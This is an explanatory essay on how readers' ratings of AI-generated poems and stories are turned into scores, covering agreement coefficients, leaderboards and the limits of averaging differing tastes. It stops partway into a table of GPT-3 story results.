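# Averaging Readers' Ratings of AI-Generated Writing: Disagreement, Taste and Fairness

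## How readers' ratings become a score for generated text

Human evaluation of generated text means asking people to read what AI systems have written and turning their opinions into a score. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce new text on request. Researchers and companies use the scores to decide which system writes better and, increasingly, what the next system will learn to write. The people who judge the text, called raters, may be paid crowd workers, experts, students or ordinary chatbot users. They rarely agree completely, so someone has to choose an aggregation, a rule that turns their judgements into one number or one ranking. A metric is any procedure that scores a text or a system, whether it calculates the score from human ratings or has only been checked against them.

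### Why a poem needs readers

Some output can be scored without raters. If a model adds two numbers, a program can compare its answer with the right one. A sentence can have more than one correct translation, but a program can still measure how close the model's version is to a reference, which is a human translation of the same sentence. BLEU, a metric from 2002, does this by counting the short word sequences that the output shares with the reference. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, still found it in more than four out of five papers on machine translation.

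The method works less well as the task becomes more open-ended. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) surveys twenty years of criticism of such metrics and concludes that a handful of references cannot cover the range of acceptable texts, least of all in open-ended tasks. Writing poetry is one of the most open-ended tasks. Two good haiku about autumn rain may have no word in common, and a clumsy imitation of Bashō, the seventeenth-century haiku poet, would share more words with his poems than a good original haiku would.

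Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place judgement tasks on a scale from facts on the surface of a text, such as how often the name Susan occurs, to judgements that draw on people's own background and beliefs. They argue that judgements of the second kind have no single correct label. Their examples are sexist and political language, but whether a poem is moving seems to fit the description at least as well.

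A program can check some features of a poem, leaving people to judge the rest. For *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues had six models write Japanese haiku. Before showing any to readers, they discarded every haiku that broke the 5-7-5 sound pattern or lacked a season word. In *Shaer* (2026), a study of Arabic poetry generation, raters judged meaning and literary quality but not metre.

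### Scales, comparisons and checklists

A Likert rating is a judgement on a short numbered scale, usually 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Oddi and colleagues mixed their generated haiku with human ones from online contests and asked 144 students at Japanese universities to score them from 1 to 5, separately for fluency, coherence, haiku-like wording and other qualities. Such scores are easy to collect and average, but one student may give a 4 where another with the same opinion gives a 3. *UniCreative* (2026), which presents a method for training models on creative writing, argues that scores in general have this problem, because an 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed point to compare it with.

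In a pairwise comparison, the rater reads two texts, such as two poems about the sea by unnamed systems, and says which is better instead of scoring each on a scale. Ranking three poems amounts to making three such comparisons. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five native speakers majoring in Korean literature read 40 sets of three poems: one by a human poet, one by the model GPT-5.2 unaided, and one by GPT-5.2 with guidance on form. They ranked each set by how naturally the poems read as human work. The researchers combined the rankings with a Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often voters prefer it to the others, so first place earned 2 points, second 1 and last 0. Out of a possible 80 points per rater, the human poems averaged 48.8, the guided ones 45.0 and the unguided ones 26.2.

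A comparison records which text a reader preferred, but not how good either one was. Choosing the better of two bad poems counts the same as choosing the better of two excellent ones.

A rubric checklist splits quality into separate requirements, each worth some number of points. In the worked example in *MatrixReward* (2026), a user asks for a love poem about a girl who gives the writer no butterflies, because butterflies leave after a while and these feelings will not. The checklist has four items, the first of which requires an original poem and rules out prose, advice and moralizing. A language model compared eight candidate poems in all 28 possible pairs on each item, though a human rater could use the same list. A formula then turned the weighted results into one score per poem, from 1.07 for the weakest to 1.95 for the strongest. A checklist makes a verdict easier to audit, but the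 verdict still depends on taste, because a person or a model had to decide beforehand that moralizing is a fault in a love poem.

### From many answers to one number

In *GENIE: Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation* (2022), Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues tried to turn the usual procedure into an ongoing service for evaluating translation, summaries, question answering and commonsense reasoning. Developers submitted their systems' output, and crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated it by picking one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Khashabi and colleagues converted the answers to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, removed workers who failed too many test questions (5 of 88 workers in one translation evaluation), averaged the rest, and ranked the systems on a public leaderboard.

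The arithmetic for poems is the same. Say three raters give a poem by system A scores of 5, 4 and 1. The poem's score is their mean, 3.33. A's second poem gets three 4s, so its score is 4, and averaging over the two poems gives A 3.67. System B's first poem gets 3, 3 and 4, its second also gets three 4s, and B comes out at 3.67 as well. The systems tie, although one of A's poems delighted one reader and repelled another while nobody felt strongly about anything B wrote. (Treating the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5 is an assumption too, one of several behind the mean.)

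A real study produces the same kind of table, but with more cells. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) examines how receiving a request in pieces affects a model's writing. Three raters each scored the same 100 texts from 1 to 5 on five aspects of writing quality, which gives about 300 ratings per aspect to summarize. Raters also compared the texts in a separate set of 30 pairs, with one rater per pair.

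Khashabi and colleagues tested whether a budget is better spent on more raters per text or on more texts. They had three raters judge each of 360 answers to open-ended questions, and repeated this on three weekdays. The stability of the result depended little on whether they used the mean or a majority vote, or a five-point scale or a yes-or-no question. Collecting one rating on each of three times as many texts, instead of three ratings on each text, improved stability most. This makes sense if the aim is a steady score for a system, but no two raters then judge the same text, so nobody can find out where they would have disagreed. That loss may be small for questions with fairly clear answers, but for poems those disagreements could be most of what there was to learn.

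Rating panels have stayed small. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 computational-linguistics papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer generated texts of all kinds. Among papers that gave the figures, the median was three raters and 170 samples. Only about 30% explained how they had settled disagreements between raters; majority vote was the most common method (38%), ahead of averaging (24%). Twenty-nine percent gave no demographic information about the raters, so readers of those papers cannot tell whose judgement the scores reflect.

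### Voting in public

An earlier count cited by Gehrmann and colleagues found Likert scales in 56% of studies. Pairwise comparisons have clearly caught up since then, with each format appearing in 22% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read. Yes-or-no judgements appeared in 26% and other numeric scales in 21%. The two surveys classify formats differently, which may explain some of the fall in Likert scales.

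Readers' ratings are also collected outside journals, through public voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described one voting site, Chatbot Arena, in 2024, when it had gathered some 240,000 votes in several months. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The names appear afterwards, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before they appear count towards the ranking.

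Arena, as the site is now called, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. The model gives each system a strength, and the chance that one system beats another depends only on their two strengths. On Arena's chess-style scale, the chance that a voter prefers a system rated d points above another is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Arena fits the strengths that make the votes cast most probable, so it can rank two systems that were never compared directly.

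On 22 November 2026, the creative-writing board of Arena (2026) listed 425 models, with scores based on 1,508,322 votes. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,525, four points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. By the formula, voters should prefer Claude Fable 5.2 to Gemini 4 Argon 50.6% of the time. Granite 4.1 8B, 259 points behind the leader, should still win nearly one in five comparisons against it. The scores also have margins of error. On 3 March, Arena (2026) gave that month's leader a score of 1,487 plus or minus 18.

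News coverage leaves out most of this. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings from the Chinese technology site IT之家, does tell readers that the scores reflect subjective preference and that gaps within the margin of error count as ties. But its headline still announces a third place on the overall board, where third and fourth were two points apart.

Visitors to Arena can ask for whatever they like, and a language model classifies which requests count as "creative writing". Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* reports a test of this classifier from when the category was built. Judged by a second model's labels, the classifier identified 96.6% of the creative requests in the sample, but only 66.7% of the requests it marked as creative belonged in the category. Those that did belong could be poems, slogans or bedtime stories, and the board has no separate score for poems.

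### Beyond the panel

Readers' answers are used to train reward models as well as to build leaderboards. A reward model learns from human preferences to score text. Its training uses pairs of texts in which the one people preferred is marked, and adjusts the model until the preferred text tends to score higher. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from the forum site Reddit, and the best of them matched the human preference in 78% of cases. A developer can then use such a model in reinforcement learning, where a system writes many stories, the reward model scores them without a reader present, and training makes stories like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses this method and tests its reward model on 500 story pairs judged by screenwriters.

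Readers' answers are also the standard for checking LLM judges, which are language models prompted to rate or compare texts in place of a person. Yang and colleagues found that under 1% of papers on text generation used LLM judges before 2023. In 2025, 46% used them and 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared the judge's answers with people's.

When researchers do check, they usually measure agreement with human raters. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which tests reward models and LLM judges on creative writing, counts a reward model as right about a pair if it gives the higher score to the text the human raters chose. A model with different but defensible taste is therefore marked wrong when it disagrees with them. Treating disagreement as error is sometimes fair. For *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), two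 scholars scored 150 generated poems in the Tang style and caught violations of the rules of classical prosody that the LLM judges had missed. Imagery and feeling have no such rules, yet the study used the two scholars' scores as the gold standard for those too.

In *Beyond Correctness*, 11 writing professionals received eight hours of training in a shared rubric, then scored texts from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 of the resulting pairs, including poems, as its answer key for creative writing. For each pair, at least two of three raters had to agree on the better text, by a clear margin. Anyone who picks an LLM judge by its results on that test is extending the preferences these raters agreed on to texts they never read. LLM judges can also influence human ratings. In *Shaer*, the average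 score from three LLM judges determined which of each system's poems the human raters saw.

Public votes also reach model developers. Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that it shares some of their feedback with developers to help them build better models. Under its earlier name, LMArena, it wrote that users' preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. Arena sells evaluations to these developers, so it has an incentive to stress its influence. But it also says that developers bring it unreleased models to test under codenames, which they would be unlikely to do if the votes made no difference to them.

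So a preference that a few people expressed about a few texts may shape what millions of others get when they ask for a poem. This makes it important to understand what the score means when the readers behind it wanted different things, and whom it may be unfair to. These might be readers with minority tastes, or people who come to a system without knowing what they want. Averaging also discards the disagreement that would point to such unfairness, so it is unclear whether anyone could notice it.

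## Error, ambiguity and difference of taste

There are several possible reasons why one rater gave a 1 to the poem that the other two scored 5 and 4. The rater may have been careless, skimming the poem at the end of a long session or clicking the wrong button. The form or the poem may have been unclear. If the form mentions only "quality", raters have to decide for themselves whether a weak rhythm matters, and if the poem doesn't make clear whether its speaker is mourning a husband or a dog, two attentive people can interpret it differently. The rater may score everything a point or two lower than other people do. Or the rater may have read the poem with care, understood the task and disliked the poem.

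Researchers can discard careless answers or reduce their effect by adding raters, rewrite an unclear form, and adjust scores arithmetically for a rater's severity. A rater's dislike of the writing is not an error, so there is nothing to correct. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021), by Basile, Plank and colleagues, sorts the sources of disagreement into the annotator (the rater), the data and the context. This is a useful start, but it groups carelessness, severity and taste under the rater, even though they mean very different things for a score.

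### The parts of a rating

A standard statistical model splits every rating into five parts:

rating = overall mean + text effect + rater severity + rater-by-text taste + error

The overall mean is the average of all the ratings. The text effect is how far a text's average rating across raters in general is above or below the overall mean. Rater severity is how far one person's scores tend to be above or below everyone else's, whatever the text. Rater-by-text taste is the amount a person reliably adds to or subtracts from a particular text's score, beyond the text effect and their own severity. Error is the part of a rating that would change if the same person rated the same text again.

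Two imaginary raters, Ana and Ben, score a plain poem and an ornate one from 1 to 5:

| | Plain poem | Ornate poem | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Poem's mean | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Ana's mean is half a point above the overall mean and Ben's is half a point below, so Ben is the more severe rater. The two poems have the same mean score. The expected score is the sum of the overall mean, the text effect and the rater's severity, which comes to 4 from Ana and 3 from Ben for either poem. Ana scored the plain poem one point higher than expected and the ornate poem one point lower, and Ben did the opposite.

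Ana may like plain poems and Ben ornate ones, or they may have identical tastes and have been distracted when they scored. Their four scores fit either explanation. Each rater scored each poem once, so the leftover point in each score could be all taste, all error, or half a point of each. Recruiting more raters or adding more poems doesn't help separate the two, because every new score brings its own unknown taste and error. An analyst can estimate only the combined size of taste and error.

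Repeat ratings can separate taste from error. If a few dozen raters score the same poems again a month later, the first four parts of each score stay the same, and any change in a person's score for a poem comes from error. Half the average squared change estimates the error variance (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). If the leftovers in the first round had a variance of 1.0 and the estimated error variance is 0.4, taste accounts for the remaining 0.6. This assumes that the raters' tastes have not changed in a month and that they have forgotten their first scores, since remembering them would make the raters look more consistent than they are.

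Comparing groups of texts or readers can also help separate taste from error. Say Ana scores ten plain poems and ten ornate ones, once each, and the plain ones average a point higher, while Ben's scores lean the other way. Slips of attention probably didn't cause this, since they would have to line up with the poems' style. Error is also an unlikely explanation if readers who grew up with rhymed verse keep scoring rhymed poems higher than other readers do. But this method only finds tastes that follow the grouping, so Ana's fondness for one poem about a kitchen like her grandmother's would still look like error.

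The model has no separate term for unclear instructions, so their effects appear as either error or taste. A rater who wavers about what "quality" means adds to the error, while one who consistently takes it to mean correct metre looks exactly like a rater with a taste for correct metre, no matter how many times the researchers repeat the exercise.

Severity is the easiest part of raters' disagreement to deal with. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023), in *A Confederacy of Models*, collected 65 stories about a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of a comic novel, with five stories from each of twelve models and five by human writers. They divided the stories into five groups, each with one story from every model and one by a human, and had each rater score a single group. A severe rater therefore lowered every system's scores alike, which kept the comparison between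 systems fair. Pairwise comparisons also remove severity, since a harsh judge still has to pick one of the two texts. Neither design separates taste from error. An Arena vote is the extreme case, because one visitor judges one pair of answers once.

### Coefficients of agreement

Many studies combine the effects of error, ambiguity and differences of taste into a single agreement coefficient, if they report agreement at all. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) reviewed 135 papers from text-generation conferences between 2008 and 2018 that included a human evaluation, and found that only 24 gave any measure of agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) sets out the assumptions and limitations of the common measures.

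The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts on which two raters gave the same answer, but it overstates how much they agree because some answers match by chance. If two people each call 80% of poems good without reading any, they will agree 68% of the time by chance, with both saying "good" for 64% of the poems and "bad" for 4%. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two had agreed on 76% of the poems, their kappa would be (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

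Krippendorff's alpha instead measures disagreement, as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing ratings, so Kraus and Kroll recommend it when the raters have not all seen the same texts. It can also treat a 1 and a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 and a 5, whereas ordinary kappa treats them as equal.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the closest of the three to the rating model. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the text effect. Severity, taste and error all lower the ICC in the form that measures absolute agreement. The ICC also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. If the poems in a set are all about equally good, there is hardly any text effect, and the ICC will be low even among readers with the same taste.

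None of these numbers identifies the cause of a disagreement, but two numbers together sometimes can. Amidei and colleagues reanalysed the scores that three experts had given to 5,822 image descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 4. Kappa was 0.52. One common guide to interpretation calls that moderate, while another advises discarding any data below 0.67. They then computed gamma, a coefficient that looks only at the order in which raters place the texts, and it came out at 0.98. Where two experts both saw a difference between two descriptions, they nearly always agreed on which was better. When they gave different scores, the third expert's were systematically higher than the second's, and the second's higher than the first's. So most of the apparent disagreement was severity. (Gamma ignores ties, of which a four-point scale produces plenty, so 0.98 makes the experts look somewhat more united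 than they were.)

### One reader and twenty-five

An intraclass correlation (ICC) can measure the reliability of one rater's scores or of a whole panel's average, and the two figures can be very different. Single-rater reliability shows how similarly two raters' scores separate the texts. Panel reliability shows how closely a second panel of the same size, drawn from the same population, would reproduce the first panel's averages.

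Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, studied 200 very short literary texts in Persian, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5-turbo. One reads, in translation, "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes". Five graduate students, all native speakers, met to agree on what the criteria meant, then independently scored every text from 1 to 3 for creativity and five other qualities. For creativity, the reliability of the five-reader average was 0.489.

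The Spearman-Brown formula relates this figure to the reliability of a single reader. If ρ is single-rater reliability, a panel of k raters has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Solving for ρ with a panel reliability of 0.489 and k = 5 gives 0.489 / (5 − 4 × 0.489), or about 0.16. About 16% of the variance in individual scores therefore came from differences between texts that the readers agreed on. The other 84% came from readers' severity, taste and error.

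Averaging doesn't change the common 16 parts, but it divides the other 84 by the number of readers. With five readers, the 84 shrinks to 16.8, so the common share is 16 out of 32.8, or 0.49. With 25 readers, it shrinks to about 3.4, and the common share rises to 16 out of 19.4, or 0.83. The table gives the results for three of the six qualities. The five-reader figures are from the study, and the others are calculated from the formula.

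| Readers | Creativity | Elaboration | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

These estimates are approximate, because they are based on published figures that average over the human and the generated texts. They also assume that any further readers would resemble the first five. Still, an average can clearly be dependable even when individual readers barely agree. Two panels of 25 would rank the Persian texts in much the same way, though two individual readers would often rank them quite differently. With three raters, the median in the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed, the reliability for a judgement like this one would be only 0.36.

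A single-rater reliability of 0.16 also fits two very different groups of readers. Readers in one group share the same taste but rate sloppily, while those in the other rate with perfect care but have tastes that hardly overlap. In both groups, the average of 25 readers has a reliability of 0.83. In the sloppy group, that average is close to the score each reader would give with more care, whereas in the careful group it is stable but may match the opinion of very few readers.

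The Persian scores contain a hint that taste did not cause all the disagreement. The form defined fluency almost as a count of ideas: a sentence scored 1 for one idea, 2 for two, and 3 for three or more. Yet the five-reader reliability for fluency was 0.491, practically the same as for creativity. A reader's preference for sentences with more or fewer ideas should hardly affect the count. Slips, differences in severity, and uncertainty about where one idea ends and the next begins probably explain most of the disagreement about fluency, unless the texts differed too little in their number of ideas. The same causes may explain a good part of the disagreement about creativity.

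### A reversal between two readers

A low coefficient does not show which way the readers disagreed. That requires looking at each reader's scores separately, as Park and Han (2026) did in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays, six by school students and 24 by four models, on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. All three gave every model a higher average total than the students. The total had a reliability of 0.605 for one reader and 0.821 for three.

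One of the criteria was natural Korean phrasing. The rubric offered 5 points if the phrasing was appropriate and 0 if it was not, for instance because it read like a translation. Single-rater reliability was 0.091, and the average scores look like this:

| Essays by | Reader A1 | Reader A2 | Reader A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 2.50 | 4.17 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4o | 4.17 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| Solar | 3.33 | 0.83 | 2.50 |
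| Qwen2 | 4.17 | 0.83 | 2.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.17 | 0.83 | 4.17 |

A1 scored every model above the students, while A2 scored every model below them. The scale had only two marks, so A1's averages imply that A1 found 19 of the 24 model essays natural, and A2's imply three. A3 put the students level with GPT-4o and ahead of the other models. The pooled averages of 3.89 for the students and 2.71 for the models look like a modest preference for the students' phrasing, which hides A1's preference for the models' phrasing and A2's strong preference for the students'.

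This looks more like a difference in standards than carelessness, since random slips would rarely shift a reader's scores for all four models in the same direction. But the evidence is thin, because the study had only three readers and six student essays, and Park and Han singled out this criterion, along with two for creativity, after inspecting all 16. The readers also knew that the set included both student and AI essays, and they recorded a guess about the source of each one as they scored it, so A2 may have been marking down essays that seemed machine-written.

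### Where readers agree more

How much people agree depends heavily on the question. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, October 2026), a study of which concepts one language model can convey to another, compiles a large set of agreement figures from earlier research. Some of the highest figures are for deciding whether something is present. Three trained coders looking for parody in television scenes reached an alpha of 0.82 (van der Wal and colleagues, 2020), and annotators marking whether forum posts disclosed the author's own medical condition reached a kappa of 0.88 (Valizadeh and colleagues, 2021).

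Agreement tends to be much lower when readers judge how good something is. Amir and colleagues (2026) had three comedians rate the originality of 240 jokes, and kappa was 0.19. Chakrabarty and colleagues (2024) had experts apply pass-or-fail tests to short stories, and kappa ranged from 0.27 for the handling of exposition to 0.66 for theme. Kaufman and colleagues (2008) had ten poets rate the creativity of 205 poems. The reliability of the whole panel was 0.83, but this works out to only about 0.33 for a single poet.

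Meaney and colleagues (2021) collected 20 ratings for each of 10,000 short texts. Agreement (alpha) was 0.52 for how offensive a text was and 0.12 for how funny it was. Careless raters would have lowered both figures, so carelessness alone does not explain the gap well. Differences in taste in humour explain it better, although the texts may also have varied more in offensiveness than in funniness, which would raise alpha for offensiveness.

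These studies can only be compared roughly, because their coefficients, scales, texts and raters all differ. Expert readers agree more with one another about prose style than lay readers do, and Spangher and colleagues point out that nearly all the high figures come from trained coders with a fixed set of definitions. So we can't tell from these figures whether people agree about parody because it is easy to recognise or because they were taught what to count.

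### Information or noise

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement between raters can be information rather than noise. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty made an early case for it in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), which lists the belief that disagreement is bad as one of seven myths of annotation. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* challenges the assumption that each item has a single correct answer. Many items have more than one, and raters disagree even about those with only one. Fleisig's *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* (2026) treats disagreement among users' preferences as a resource for training and evaluating models that have to serve a whole population.

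Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018) argued in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* that some causes of disagreement about generated text are "ineliminable". In a 2019 paper, they named background knowledge, preconceptions about language and level of education as such causes. They had tried to eliminate disagreement while writing guidelines for judging computer-generated questions, but some remained after several rounds of discussion, revision and trial.

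They also warned in 2018 that researchers who concentrate on reducing disagreement may reward text that is less like natural human language. This could happen with the Korean essays, where the models led the students by 18.35 points out of 100. The students scored higher on natural phrasing and the two creativity criteria, where the readers agreed least. Dropping those three criteria as unreliable would widen the models' lead to about 23.3 points out of 75. Spelling, on which all three readers gave every model essay full marks, would remain. The new score would be more reliable, but it would give even more weight to correctness and organisation than the original did.

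The reply to perspectivism is that researchers can remove much of the disagreement by running their studies better. Kraus and Kroll accept that some differences in judgement are real, but they object to keeping every answer for that reason, because every set of ratings also contains mistakes. They recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and small pilot studies. After a pilot, researchers should check whether a clearer task would have prevented the disagreements or whether the raters were relying on personal judgement.

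That is good advice, but it has limits. The Persian readers had their session to agree on the criteria and the Korean readers helped write their own rubric, yet neither group came close to agreeing on creativity. One session is light training, so more might have helped.

Training can also raise agreement without removing any error. If an instructor teaches raters that moralizing is a fault in a love poem, those who used to enjoy it will start marking it down, and the agreement coefficient will rise because the raters have learned the instructor's taste. Kraus and Kroll repeat a similar warning from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein (1999) about researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television programmes by violence. They worked so hard on getting raters to agree that *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of amateur clips, ended up in the same category as the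 crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a classification few viewers would have agreed with.

A rise in agreement after training doesn't prove that the earlier disagreement was error. Training is easiest to justify for tasks like counting the ideas in a sentence, where raters who understood the definition would probably welcome the correction. It is harder to justify for attractiveness, because raters can fully understand the definition and still prefer different poems.

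### Evidence that would decide a case

Deciding whether a particular disagreement comes from error, ambiguity or taste requires evidence beyond the original scores. The two Korean readers, for example, disagreed about natural phrasing. If A2 scored the same essays again a month later and found most of the model-written essays natural, A2's first scores would have been largely error.

If A2's scores held, the next step would be to have both readers underline whatever sounded unnatural. They might be defining "unnatural" differently, with A2 counting every phrase that sounded translated and A1 counting only outright mistakes. A clearer form should then bring their scores together, and both readers should be able to confirm that its question is the one they thought they were answering. Or they might underline the same phrases, but A1 doesn't mind them. That would be a difference of taste, and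 a reader's known dislike of translated-sounding phrases should predict low scores for essays that contain them, including new ones.

Most of these checks could miss prejudice against machine writing. A reader who marks down whatever seems machine-made will do so again next month and on new essays. Researchers could test for this prejudice by telling some readers that an essay is a student's work and others that it is a model's. If the label changes the score, the readers are responding to more than the phrasing, and whoever uses the scores has to decide whether that response should count.

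Confirming that two people differ in taste doesn't show how common each taste is. A2's taste might be unusual, or a third of Korean readers might share it. Finding out requires many people to rate the same texts, which is the opposite of the design that Khashabi and colleagues found best for a steady system score. Repeat ratings take less work. The five Persian readers each needed about two hours to rate all 200 texts, so a complete second round would take about ten hours in total.

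## What an average of ratings stands for

Suppose researchers have run all these checks on a panel of readers and found no carelessness or misunderstanding, only two tastes. The readers have scored three short stories, P, Q and R, from 0 to 10:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of readers | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 40% of readers | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Mean | 6.0 | 7.4 | 8.8 |

R has the highest mean, although 60% of the readers like it least of the three stories. Whether that result is sensible depends on what those readers meant by an 8. They may have enjoyed all three stories and not much mind which one they get, in which case R is only slightly worse for them and spares the other 40% from P. Or they may be too polite to rate any story below 8, so that their 8 expresses as much dislike as someone else's 0.

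If the majority were being polite, an analyst could stretch each reader's scores to fill the whole scale. The majority's 8 becomes 0, their 9 becomes 5 and their 10 stays at 10. The minority's scores already run from 0 to 10, so they don't change. The means are now 6 for P, 5 for Q and 4 for R. This reverses the ranking, even though no reader has changed their mind.

Correcting for severity doesn't solve the problem. Subtracting each reader's own average (9 for the majority, 5 for the minority) lowers all three means by the same amount, so R stays 2.8 points ahead of P. The problem comes from how widely the two groups spread their scores, which the correction doesn't change.

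### Equal steps and rounding

In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) worked out what must be true of raters for a mean rating to reflect their preferences. They used the economic concept of utility, the benefit a person gets from something. On this view, a rater who gives a story a 4 is estimating its utility, and a researcher who averages the ratings is estimating the average utility of a system's stories.

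That calculation requires the steps of the scale to be equal. For some readers, the step from 1 (unreadable) to 2 (merely dull) may matter twice as much as any other. If such a reader scores one system's two stories 3 and 3, and another's 1 and 5, both systems average 3, but the reader is better off with the pair of 3s. Counting the step from 1 to 2 as two units and each of the others as one, the 3s are worth three units each, while the 1 and the 5 are worth zero and five, or 2.5 on average. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales treated the steps as equal, and only one of them justified doing so.

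Rounding can give the worse system a higher mean rating even when the steps are equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a rater who has an exact utility in mind, somewhere between 0 and 5, and rounds it up to the next whole number. Suppose system X always writes stories worth 2.9 to this rater, who gives each one a 3. Half of system Y's stories are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1, so they get 3s and 4s. X is better on average, by 2.9 to 2.6, but Y has the higher mean rating, by 3.5 to 3.

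Rounding up inflates a system's mean by the average distance from its stories' utilities to the next whole number. The ranking of two systems reverses if the worse system's inflation exceeds the better system's by more than the true gap between their means. The inflation is always less than one point, so systems more than a point apart keep their order. Smaller gaps are common, however, since a new system is often only slightly better than existing ones.

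The example is contrived, because all of X's stories are equally good. If both systems' stories vary widely in quality, each system gains about half a point from rounding, so most of the effect cancels out. The risk of being misled by rounding is greatest on short scales, such as the three-point one that the Persian readers used. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, such as 0 to 100.

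### Good and bad draws

P, Q and R are single stories, but a leaderboard ranks systems. Asking a system for a story is like drawing a ticket in a lottery. A mean rating over many stories reflects a person's preference between systems only if they rank lotteries by expected utility, which is the average utility of the tickets.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people do this if their preferences obey four axioms. The people can compare any two lotteries, and their preferences never run in a circle. If they like X better than Y and Y better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to them as Y. Under the fourth axiom, called independence, mixing the same third lottery into X and Y in the same proportion never changes which of the two they prefer.

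Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that the independence axiom often fails for text generators. Suppose a company prefers system X to system Y, and then both acquire the same small chance of producing offensive text. Under the axiom, the company should still prefer X. In practice, it may find both systems unusable and no longer prefer either.

An economist could say that the company is still maximising expected utility, but assigns such an enormous loss to offensive text that the difference in quality no longer matters. In that case the problem is the rating form, because a scale whose lowest mark is 1 can't record an enormous loss. Pairwise comparisons have the same weakness. A system can win most of its comparisons and still be the one nobody would use, because a disastrous answer counts as only one lost comparison. This matters more to a company choosing a chatbot than to somebody who wants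 a poem and can ask for another.

### Shared endpoints

The choice between P and R depends on the remaining premise, which concerns different people's scales. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky build on a 2003 proof by Craig Boutilier, which gives conditions for legitimately averaging utilities across people. Everyone has to agree on which outcomes are best and worst, and everyone has to give those two outcomes the same top and bottom scores. Giving all the raters the same 0-to-10 form doesn't ensure this, as the polite majority shows.

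Translation can come close to meeting the conditions. Researchers can show every rater a correct translation and a wrong one, and say that these mark the ends of the scale. They couldn't do the same for ghost stories, because no ghost story would be accepted by all readers as the best possible. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that researchers can't average raters' scores for open-ended writing into a preference, however carefully they design the scale.

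Stretching the scores afterwards is no substitute. It gives every reader the same top and bottom marks, but the readers still don't agree on what those marks stand for, since P is the best story for the majority and the worst for the minority. The result also depends on which other texts are in the set. If the readers also score a page of gibberish and everyone gives it 0, the majority's scores already run from 0 to 10, so stretching changes nothing and R is back in first place.

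In this case, a single gibberish reference text would show that the majority didn't give their 8s just to be polite. It couldn't show that their pleasure in P equals the minority's pleasure in R, and neither could any arithmetic on the scores.

### A test on GPT-3 stories

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed to avoid these premises by leaving the averaging over texts to the raters. In their method, system-level probabilistic assessment, a rater reads several texts from each of two systems, X and Y, and then estimates the chance, from 0 to 100, that X is a better writer than Y. Researchers average these estimates over raters and test whether the result differs from 50.

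They tried the method on four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. From smallest to largest, these are called ada, babbage, curie and davinci. Ninety crowd workers each read continuations of five story prompts by all four models and by a human writer, 25 texts in all. They estimated five probabilities, then rated one story by each writer from 1 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected readers to prefer each model to the next smaller one, to prefer the human to ada, and to be indifferent between the human and davinci. These were the results, with "yes" where a result matched the expectation at the 10% significance level:

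| Comparison | Mean probability that the first is better | As expected? | Difference in mean rating | As expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
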